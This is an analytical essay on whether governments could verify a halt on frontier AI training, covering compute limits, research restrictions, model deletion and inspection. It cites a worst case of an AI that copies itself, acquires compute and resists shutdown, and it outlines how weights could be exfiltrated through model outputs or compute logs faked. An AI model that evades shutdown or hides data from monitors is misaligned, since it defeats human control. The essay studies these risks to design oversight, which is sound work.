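A violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents would finish soonest, after 22 months, by waiting about eleven months and then training for eleven. Starting at once would take 30 months, and waiting until a three-month run fits on those chips would take 28 in total. A violator with only 1,000 H100-equivalents would need at least about 47 months. At sixtyfold progress, the violator with 10,000 could finish in only about 10 months.

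So the length of the halt matters as much as the size of the site. At threefold progress, a one-year halt would end before this violator finished, but a five-year halt would give it more than enough time, even with 1,000 chips. This calculation somewhat overstates what the violator could do. It ignores breakdowns and counts only the final run, not the experiments before it. It also assumes that methods keep improving and that the violator can get the better ones.

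### Whether a compute limit slows progress by itself

Methods might not keep improving at the old rate once the largest runs stop, because some innovations, called scale-dependent, save more compute the larger the run. The standard example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments it needed about 6 times less compute than the older LSTM design for runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 28 times less at 10¹⁷. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated progress from 2017 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Part of that progress therefore came from the same two changes saving more compute as runs grew, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas.

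Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that training efficiency would improve more slowly under a halt. Efficiency improved about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved only about 155-fold if runs had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute needed would then have halved about every 13 months instead of every seven. At that pace the example run would take about 43 months to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents. Even this may be too fast, because the one-off switch to Transformers accounts for nearly all of the 155-fold gain. Tadepalli reports that innovations that help equally at every scale improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold over eleven years. If only those innovations continued, a tenfold fall in the compute needed would take around 25 years.

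Forethought therefore thinks that a hard limit on training runs would last longer than the MIRI draft assumes, and that this weakens the case for banning research. The same reasoning would count against plans that let training runs grow but try to freeze research, because larger runs make good methods easier to spot and so make algorithms harder to hold back.

This result is encouraging for supporters of a halt, but it depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP while the conclusions extend to 10²³. The experiments also left out better data and post-training, which seem to have driven much of the recent progress. Capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is some evidence against the idea that progress depends on scale. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning, the main recent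 advance in post-training, also works better at scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

A cap would also change what researchers work on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* covers years when compute was growing fast and developers had strong reason to look for methods suited to very large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a model in which capabilities stagnate if compute stops growing, but it also raises the possibility that developers facing a long-term limit would keep getting better at using small runs. Academic laboratories are already doing this to some extent.

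People also disagree about whether inventing a scale-dependent method requires a large computer. The survey in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. One commenter called this false because the three largest advances in the survey had all first appeared at tiny scale, but accepted that the versions in use today probably owe something to bigger experiments. If small groups can find the ideas and need large runs only to confirm them, a compute limit would slow progress without stopping it, and anyone with a hidden cluster could do the confirming there.

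### Slowing the fall by restricting research

Koopmanschap and Barten consider each size of site on its own and leave it to others to work out how much governments could slow the shift to smaller sites. The main reply to their view is that governments could slow this shift a great deal by restricting the research that causes it. Peter Barnett thinks some such restrictions would probably be necessary for any halt of more than a few months. Scher and colleagues include restrictions of this kind in their draft but want them to be as narrow as possible.

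In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, from June 2026, Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10% of the effort a threefold yearly improvement would shrink to about 12%, and the example run would take 21 years to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents instead of 25 months. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, an effect that Tadepalli's model allows for.

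It is hard to check that the research has stopped. Scher cites an earlier study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to come up with about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. About half of the relevant research is thus far below any breaking point that Koopmanschap and Barten consider, and searching for chips will not stop it.

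Inspectors would have to watch people instead. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Scher lists 28 ways of checking on them and their employers, and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most useful against secret projects. Several of these methods have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may visit any site at short notice if a member state requests it, although none ever has. Within AI companies, software could screen code for forbidden research and pass only the suspicious cases to a human.

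One of Scher's proposals would use monitoring at large sites to make small-scale research less useful. A team that discovered a better method on a few chips would want to use it on a big cluster, and nearly all big clusters would be monitored. Inspectors could review the training code there and reject any method that was unknown when the agreement started. This does nothing about a team with a large hidden cluster, and Scher calls secret data centers the hardest problem. Restricting research and finding hidden chips therefore depend on each other, because research limits keep dangerous runs large enough to find, and finding hidden clusters denies violators the means to test what they discover.

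Both would become harder if AI models could do the research themselves. Today a secret project needs skilled people, and others may recognise them, notice their absence or persuade them to talk. Once models can replace these people, Scher notes, a violator needs only compute. An agreement that took effect after that would lose most of the advantage of having so few researchers to monitor. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research.

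### An ever wider perimeter

Opponents of a long pause object that if inspectors kept up with improving methods by lowering the size at which monitoring starts, they would need more and more surveillance. An early version of this objection, from 2023, is that as training gets cheaper, a great many people could eventually afford to train a dangerous model. Much of the progress in algorithms also comes from small experiments and openly published ideas, and stopping that would mean policing what most people regard as free speech. Enforcement would have to be worldwide, because any country that refused to join could become very rich, much as tax havens profit from other countries' taxes. On this argument, a pause of more than a few decades would probably need something like a global police state.

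The figures from the search for data centers support the first part of this view. Lowering the threshold from 10 megawatts to 0.1 megawatts multiplies the number of known data centers to check by between 8 and 90, not counting the millions of ordinary buildings that draw as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that enforcement gets more expensive as the threshold falls. Peter Barnett accepts that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the methods for verifying research to suppress dissent or legitimate science, though whistleblower programmes carry little of that risk.

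The objection is much weaker against a short halt. If methods improved threefold a year without any research limits, the example run would still need about 11,000 H100-equivalents after two years. Inspectors could concentrate on the thousand or so largest data centers and on tracing the chips that records do not account for, which would be intrusive for the companies concerned but would hardly affect anyone else. The objection applies mainly to a halt of several decades, which the MIRI draft allows for. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on how well the research limits worked. After ten years, the run would still need more than 30,000 H100-equivalents if the limits cut progress to 12% a year, but only two if they failed and methods kept improving threefold a year.

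Long before violators became impossible to find, governments would have to decide how much searching they were prepared to do. They could probably keep finding smaller sites for some time after their citizens stopped tolerating the search, so a long halt may well end because people refuse the surveillance. Research limits would delay that refusal, but they would replace the search of many buildings with close and lasting scrutiny of thousands or even tens of thousands of researchers.

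## The view that the limit is the first dangerous model

Searching for hidden chips and watching researchers are both meant to stop a training run before it finishes. Peter Barnett thinks governments may get only one chance to do this, because once somebody has trained a sufficiently dangerous model, a halt has to control the use of a file that already exists. He considers that so much harder that governments should aim to prevent anyone from training such a model.

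He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop another model that could, or be modified to do either. A model whose most dangerous ability was excellent AI research would therefore count.

### Why use is harder to stop than training

A frontier model needs thousands of chips to train but only a handful to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model. The MIRI draft treaty leaves a cluster of 16 unmonitored because it is too slow for a forbidden training run, but such a cluster could start running a finished model the day it received the weights.

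Copies of the model also exist before anyone knows what it can do. During training, developers keep copies of the weights on many machines and save snapshots, called checkpoints. A government that reacts to a worrying test result has to account for all of these, and for any copy that someone took before the government began to look.

If the authorities enforcing a halt can't account for every copy of a dangerous model, they have to stop people from running the copies. Barnett describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could look for forbidden uses, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Either way, even small clusters would have to move to monitored sites. He expects this to be far more costly than not training the model, and possibly too difficult to do.

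### Proving that a model is gone

An inspector can confirm that a missile is gone by watching engineers cut it up, but watching an engineer delete a file confirms only that one copy is gone. To satisfy a rival, a government would have to show that no other copy exists on any drive in the country, which it might be unable to do even if there were no other copies.

Good records would help, but Barnett doubts that they would be enough to verify that a model had been deleted. Even with tamper-proof logs of the whole training run, someone might reconstruct the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer, whom the rival suspects, could do this more easily than any outsider. In June 2026 Barnett called verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

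*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) deals with removing the influence of particular training records from a model, rather than deleting the model itself. One of its tests compares the model before and after the removal, so it works only if someone has kept the old version, whereas a rival government wants to know that no one has kept a copy.

It may be easier to show that copies never left a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data line into and out of a data center. The taps would compute a hash of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and the operator would have to produce matching data on request. The design is for sites that serve customers, but if a similar system ran from the first day of training, inspectors would have evidence that no copy had left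 by wire. They would still need guards and searches to stop someone from walking out with a drive, and the taps would provide no evidence about models that already exist.

### A model kept inside one company

How much a halt on deployment can achieve depends on who holds the model's weights. If one company keeps them on its own servers, a government can order it to stop running the model, which would cut off everyone with lawful access. The government may be satisfied with the company's compliance even if a foreign rival is not.

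A ban on public release would do much less, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic made an early version of the model available to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage internal systems. In April the company decided against general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It instead gave a small number of partners access for cyber defence. Anthropic wrote that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model from general release.

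Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, describes wide internal use of Mythos Preview for research, model training and security, some of it without frequent human involvement. In June Anthropic released a successor. A law against public release that spring would have required little change from the company, and staff could have kept using the model to build the next one.

A government that wanted to regulate a company's internal use of a model would have to decide who may run it and for what. It could do this at the point where the company already reviews the model before deploying it internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes such a review, which the company currently runs itself.

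### A model offered as an online service

When a provider sells access to a model over the internet, customers send requests to its servers and never receive the weights, so the provider can change the terms at any time. Anthropic's June model came in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a few trusted partners. A government could require similar restrictions, or require the provider to cut off some customers or close the service, and the change would take effect as soon as the provider obeyed.

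It would not undo what customers had already gained, including any answers they had saved to train their own models. Someone who had broken into the servers might also have hidden pieces of the weights in the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates that checking the answers would stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model this way from about a day to more than 200 days. Such checks can limit the leak but cannot stop it, according to *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026). Two hundred days is short compared with a halt of several years, though the thief would risk detection throughout.

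Closing the service would also leave the company's researchers with the model unless the order covered internal use.

### A model whose weights are public

Once a model's weights are published, nobody controls all the copies. A government could still forbid cloud companies to host the model, order websites to remove it and punish people who use it. That would probably end most commercial use and put off casual users, but it would not stop a determined group with a dozen or so chips. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few people, Barnett thinks the authorities might prevent further spread, but they could hardly verify that they had succeeded.

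His worst case is a model that can run without people, obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. He cites a RAND report that considers extreme responses, such as setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere or shutting down the global internet. He thinks even these might fail, partly because some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

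### When running a model produces progress

A model that can do AI research undermines a limit on training because people can use it to find methods that let a permitted run produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. Suppose such a model doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, so that the compute needed for a given capability fell ninefold a year instead of threefold. The example run, which needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, would then need only 10,000 after about 13 months instead of 25.

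Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company expects the true gain was lower.

It also had a group of Claude agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

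The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying the acceleration of AI research across Anthropic as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica's summary of the assessment, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. These figures describe benchmark progress at a company that was free to train, so they cannot show how fast methods would improve under a halt, but they do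 make a doubling seem less hypothetical.

Inspectors would also find this kind of use hard to identify. MIRI's *Summary* of a paper on verification explains that the fast links required for large-scale training help distinguish it from inference. But a model improving a training method and a model writing ordinary software are both doing inference, so inspectors would probably have to see what people had asked the model to do to tell them apart.

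### Whether anyone would recognise the model in time

Barnett concedes that even once a model exists, nobody knows how to measure whether it could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Events at Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of how much this matters, because the company had set itself a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research.

In April Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, which it then described as compressing two years of progress into one. The model's gains were above the earlier trend, but the company attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the company's objective tests, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and staff impressions.

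In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found its conclusion on automated research inadequately supported. Among other problems, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

The company's policy from July sets the threshold at progress, observed or expected, that is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

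Anthropic told investors early that month that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the company had already done so. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On 10 November Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

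So a company with full access to its own models and a threshold it had written itself took months to reach a conclusion that outsiders could still dispute. The delay would matter more for a halt, which has to come before the training run, than for a commercial safety policy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who also work with METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

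Barnett's category is vaguer than Anthropic's threshold. He puts no number on "substantially", and whether a model helps to build something catastrophic depends on what its successors are like. His paper treats the models of June 2026 as outside the category. A reader who took METR's figures seriously and expected dangerous successors soon could argue that the November models fall inside it, while a reader who thought such successors were decades away would disagree. Testing the current models would not resolve that disagreement.

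A treaty therefore could not use the category as its trigger. It would have to rely on a training compute threshold, set low enough to allow for uncertainty about where danger begins. Barnett similarly advises governments to act early instead of waiting for a clear signal. Such a limit would also forbid many harmless models, which people who doubt the danger have no reason to accept.

### How much a hidden copy could do

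His argument is strongest for dangers that need only one copy of a model. A person who wants help with a weapon or a break-in can get it from a single copy running on a dozen chips, which inspectors are unlikely to notice.

Automated research needs more compute. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could hold about 76 copies of a one-terabyte model, each handling several requests at once. Those copies might amount to a sizeable research staff, but they would leave almost no chips for experiments. Anthropic expects that if AI did all the research, compute would largely determine how fast it progressed. Many good methods have come from very small experiments, so a hidden copy could probably still produce useful ideas, but its owner would struggle to turn them into a frontier model without a much larger site. Barnett makes a similar qualification for models that become more capable when they run for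 longer on each problem. If they need a lot of compute to become dangerous this way, only large clusters could provide it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

Two rival governments might therefore live with some doubt about deletion, provided neither could secretly run the model on a large scale. That depends on checking inference at known sites, and researchers have made progress on such checks. An operator can record each request and answer, and an inspector can rerun a sample. The results often differ slightly because chips round numbers in different orders, so a cheating operator could blame a mismatch on rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that, except in a few software routines, the results matched to the last bit when the inspector knew the hardware, the software and the number of requests the chips had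 processed together. Cankaya also wrote a program that predicts the exact results of several Nvidia chips without using one, though the full test covered a model far smaller than those at the frontier.

Inspectors would have to repeat only a sample of the work. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. Their taps would reveal only results that leave the site, however, so they could miss a secret job whose results stayed inside, such as a better successor model trained and kept in the same building. The researchers are working on further taps between the chips, which would make such a job harder to hide.

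Most of this work concerns large sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how to oversee thousands of chips over several months, and deliberately exclude smaller uses. They expect states could probably get around the chip-based methods until researchers solve a list of open problems. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

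Containment also fails if someone steals the weights. MIRI suggests that monitoring every copy of a model may be possible if a small number of data centers can keep the weights secure. Keeping the model secret is a poor substitute for securing it, because inspectors would not know about it either. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company published its risk assessment, which also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors posed a significant risk with this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones. A government that meant to rely on containment would have to impose stricter security before training began, when nobody could yet show that the model would need it.

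## The view that a halt is available whenever governments want it

The American or Chinese government could order tighter security at its AI companies tomorrow and send inspectors to check on it. Some supporters of restraint conclude that no technical obstacle remains and that governments could halt frontier AI whenever they wanted. Choussat and Khoja make this case in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). They argue that auditors with full access to the major AI companies could police a US–China slowdown with methods that exist now. Their opponents say that a deal with China must wait for years of research because the Chinese state could fool any device that monitored its chips, but Choussat and Khoja would rely on auditors instead of such devices.

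They write about pacing, but if Peter Barnett is right that pacing and halting need largely the same machinery, the argument applies to both.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work on site at frontier companies in each other's countries. The inspectors could examine hardware, question staff, and read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Much of this material already exists. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of their experiments.

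Inspectors with this access could enforce rules much more specific than a training compute threshold. To keep AI from automating AI research, they could audit the jobs that use the most compute, limit how long agents work unsupervised, and forbid AI systems from starting training runs. They could also test a model before and after post-training and block its deployment if it had become too much more capable, while still allowing safety training. Staff could no longer secretly use a powerful model to design its successor, because the inspectors would see their requests.

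The weak point is that the inspected companies produce the records. A single dishonest team would struggle to fake them, because the messages, code and chip logs would all have to agree. A company working with its own government might manage it, or might move the forbidden work to an undeclared site. Choussat and Khoja would compare the chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites. Their case therefore depends on inspectors being able to track the chips and what the chips compute.

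### Accounting for the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how countries could verify a halt. Each country lists its AI data centers and the chips in them, and inspectors visit to check a random sample. Cameras and perimeter controls make it hard to move chips out. The operator logs every job the chips run, and inspectors verify enough of the log to show that the unverified chip-hours could not add up to a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this last check compute accounting.

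Inspectors would need the operator's code and data to re-run a sample of the logged jobs, so they would have to work in a data center that both governments trust to keep secrets. They can also estimate how much work the chips did from power use or the traffic between chips, and check whether the declared jobs explain all of it. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems with both methods. Researchers cannot yet predict precisely how hard a set of chips should be working on a given job, or reliably detect code written to make a false log pass the test.

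A lower limit requires more precise accounting. At a site with 100,000 H100s, inspectors who enforced the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by accounting alone could leave no more than three hours of the site's work unexplained each year. Ordinary faults and idle time would exceed that. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, they could leave almost a third of the year's work unexplained and still know that no forbidden run had taken place there.

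Choussat and Khoja's proposal to audit the biggest jobs has the same limitation. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy a third of the site for a year, and an auditor could hardly miss it, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy only one chip in a hundred for twelve days. Their method is therefore much more convincing for detecting frontier runs than for enforcing the MIRI draft's limit, which would require inspectors to understand the small jobs too.

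Governments could also avoid relying on logs by restricting the links between chips, since training needs much faster links than inference does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' requests but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but would never see the code. A group of 128 H100s would take about 250 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP but three months to perform 10²⁴, so the MIRI limit would need smaller groups, perhaps of 16 chips.

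If all of this failed, governments could still switch the chips off while a rival's inspectors watched. Finke mentions a less drastic arrangement, in which each government holds a key to the other's AI infrastructure and can stop that infrastructure by withholding the key. Nobody has built such a system, and Finke's proposal does not depend on one.

### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that many of the ideal verification tools did not exist yet, but that physical access could often substitute for them. For example, inspectors can count the chips in a room years before engineers can build a chip that reliably reports its own location. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more cautious in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data center computation today, but could after about five years of serious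 effort.

The table gives estimates for the main methods, some of which assume that governments or companies invest heavily in the work.

| Method | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | less than a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | little preparation, effect uncertain | Baker and colleagues |
| Secure device beside each chip that reports its location | one to two years, then a year to produce and fit | Scher and Thiergart |
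| New chips that report their location securely | at least two years, then over a year to replace old ones | Scher and Thiergart |
| Checks on data center computation that protect secrets | a few years | Harack and colleagues |

Choussat and Khoja say a slowdown is ready now, while Harack and colleagues say that compliance with rules of this kind largely can't be verified now. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about secrecy. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, that a treaty may have to cover that work, and that states will insist on protecting it. Choussat and Khoja assume that frightened governments will let rivals inspect them. The best argument that the main obstacle is political will is that, if governments did accept that much exposure, much of the missing verification technology would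 no longer be essential.

However, a government that wants secrecy as well as a halt has to start preparing years before it needs either. Scher and Thiergart made their two-year estimate two years ago, but the two years begin only when someone funds the work. According to Peter Barnett, the tools for monitoring chips were still prototypes in June 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

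Crude measures might cover the gap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, estimates that restrictions such as slow links between chips might take a year to install, and that developers would probably need at least another year to get round them. Governments could use those two years to build something sturdier. But this assumes that AI is not yet speeding up research dramatically. If an agreement began after that point, the post concludes, "all bets are off". On that view, governments could impose a halt now but might not be able to later.

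### The START precedent

Choussat and Khoja cite nuclear arms control as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. For more than two decades, American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases and counted warheads by hand. Finke considers the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI, because it combined detailed technical limits with sophisticated checks. START makes it hard to argue that a data center is in principle too sensitive for a rival to enter.

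Harack and colleagues argue instead that new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War gave leaders more realistic options, and eventually allowed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Governments that seem unwilling to halt AI may therefore be unwilling partly because they lack ways to verify a halt.

A halt on frontier AI would be harder to verify than a limit on nuclear warheads. Inspectors can count warheads without learning how they work, and the count stays accurate unless someone moves them. A chip looks the same whatever it is computing, and its owner can switch it from permitted to forbidden work in seconds. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor chips continuously and know something about the jobs they run, the information that companies and armies most want to protect.

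Cheating could also matter more under a halt than under START. START left each side with thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. A hidden training run could give the violator a model that nobody else had, so inspectors of a halt would have to catch much smaller violations than arms inspectors did.

START also came 42 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Governments that waited as long to agree on AI would be dealing with a very different technology.

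### Military sites and trade secrets

Some sites will stay closed to inspectors whatever the treaty says. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work, since no army wants a rival to examine the software in its drones. But a halt on training could let armies keep using finished models in their weapons, and inspectors would only need to confirm that no military site was training a more capable one.

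States could build AI data centers away from sensitive bases, so that inspectors could enter the data centers without entering the bases. They could also exempt military sites too small for a forbidden run, though the size threshold would depend on the compute limit. A closed site with 1,000 H100s would need more than 30 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, but exempting a site of that size would be a serious loophole under the MIRI limit.

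For larger military sites, Harack and colleagues propose installing simple monitoring hardware and building a data center that both sides have inspected and trust. The data center would check samples of the sites' work and report whether they followed the rules, without revealing their contents. Until such a system exists, a government could not have both a strict halt and a large secret AI site.

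In response to concerns about trade secrets, Choussat and Khoja argue that there is little left to protect. Staff move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or hack the servers. This is partly convincing, but leaks arrive late and in pieces, whereas inspectors with access to all the code and messages of a leading company would learn everything at once. If nothing stayed secret, it would also be harder to explain why American models are still months ahead.

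Inspection would show a rival country's inspectors how the leading country builds its best models. Nobody could use that knowledge for a large training run during the halt, but the rival could use it afterwards, and the leading country might resume development with no lead in methods. A government that accepted inspection would therefore also be accepting a more even race after the halt, unless it relied on measures that do not expose code, such as slower links.

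Companies might object more strongly than governments, but a determined government can overrule them, as governments already do when they send inspectors into banks and nuclear power plants. The greater danger may be that governments misuse the access that verification gives them. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without safeguards could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

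If the United States or China refused access altogether, Choussat and Khoja think the other could still slow it down with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. That would not be a halt by agreement, and they warn that retaliatory sabotage could escalate into wider conflict.

### Whether the will could appear

Scher and Thiergart assume that every major power has the kind of political will the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Baker and colleagues cite those attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis as cases where a grave threat led to quick cooperation, even between rivals. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, so the evidence that political will can change comes mostly from American domestic politics.

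*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, found that 64% think AI is developing too quickly in the United States and 8% think it is developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% think it is developing too quickly, as do 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half say this about competing with China.

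These answers don't amount to support for a halt. People who think AI is moving too fast may want better rules or fewer data centers, and the pollsters did not ask what they would give up to slow it. Many Americans also lack confidence in the politicians who would have to act. According to AP-NORC, only 31% approve of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trust neither party to do a good job. Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage.

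Congress is changing faster than the White House. Data centers became an issue in major races before the November midterms, and Democrats will control Congress from January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

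The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican are drafting, goes furthest. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any use, including internal use, which a ban on public release would miss. This is close to the domestic half of whole-lab inspection.

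The draft bill would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The bill provides for pacing, but if CAISI could set the permitted growth at zero, the result would be a unilateral halt.

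The bill is far from becoming law. It has one Republican sponsor, and the president, who opposes a slowdown, would have to sign it unless two-thirds of both chambers overrode a veto. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the emergency power would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the growth limits would take effect in mid-2028. By then, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about fivefold if it fell threefold a year, or about thirtyfold at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year.

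Even the current administration, which opposes a slowdown, has adopted some oversight of frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues describe its present approach as, in effect, approving advanced models before release, and a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These measures do not slow training, but a later president who wanted a halt could build on them.

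### Keeping a halt going

Governments also have to keep wanting a halt after agreeing to one. Finke examined eight international agreements, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found that none set conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover members who want to leave early.

The START treaties are a mixed precedent for a halt. The 1991 treaty was to last 15 years and let either side leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. Its successor, New START, had a similar withdrawal clause. The two governments extended New START shortly before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, accusing the United States of breaking the treaty, which has now expired.

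Other agreements have lasted longer. The United States kept to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles, for thirty years before withdrawing in 2002. North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none has left the Biological Weapons Convention, though members accuse each other of violating it. But Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Three of the governments that abandoned a limit, those of the United States, Russia and Japan, belonged to leading military powers, and a halt on AI would depend on governments of that kind.

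Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years at first. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly gaining the chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took roughly that long to build.

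Exits like these make a halt easier to sign but harder to keep. If the United States and China each had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, the halt would have about a 60% chance of lasting five years and a 13% chance of lasting twenty. Companies that expected it to lapse could prepare to resume as soon as it did, and they would know when to lobby against renewal. The public might also lose interest, because a successful halt would prevent some accidents like those that had made people want it. Finke points out that a quiet period under the limits would be poor evidence that development would be safe without them.

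If each government held a key to the other's chips, neither could easily restart on its own. Finke's main scenario has no such keys, so the penalty for leaving is mostly a loss of reputation. Stronger ties might keep governments in the agreement, but some would refuse to sign, and Finke thinks members are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. The MIRI draft might have to last for decades, so it would face this problem repeatedly.

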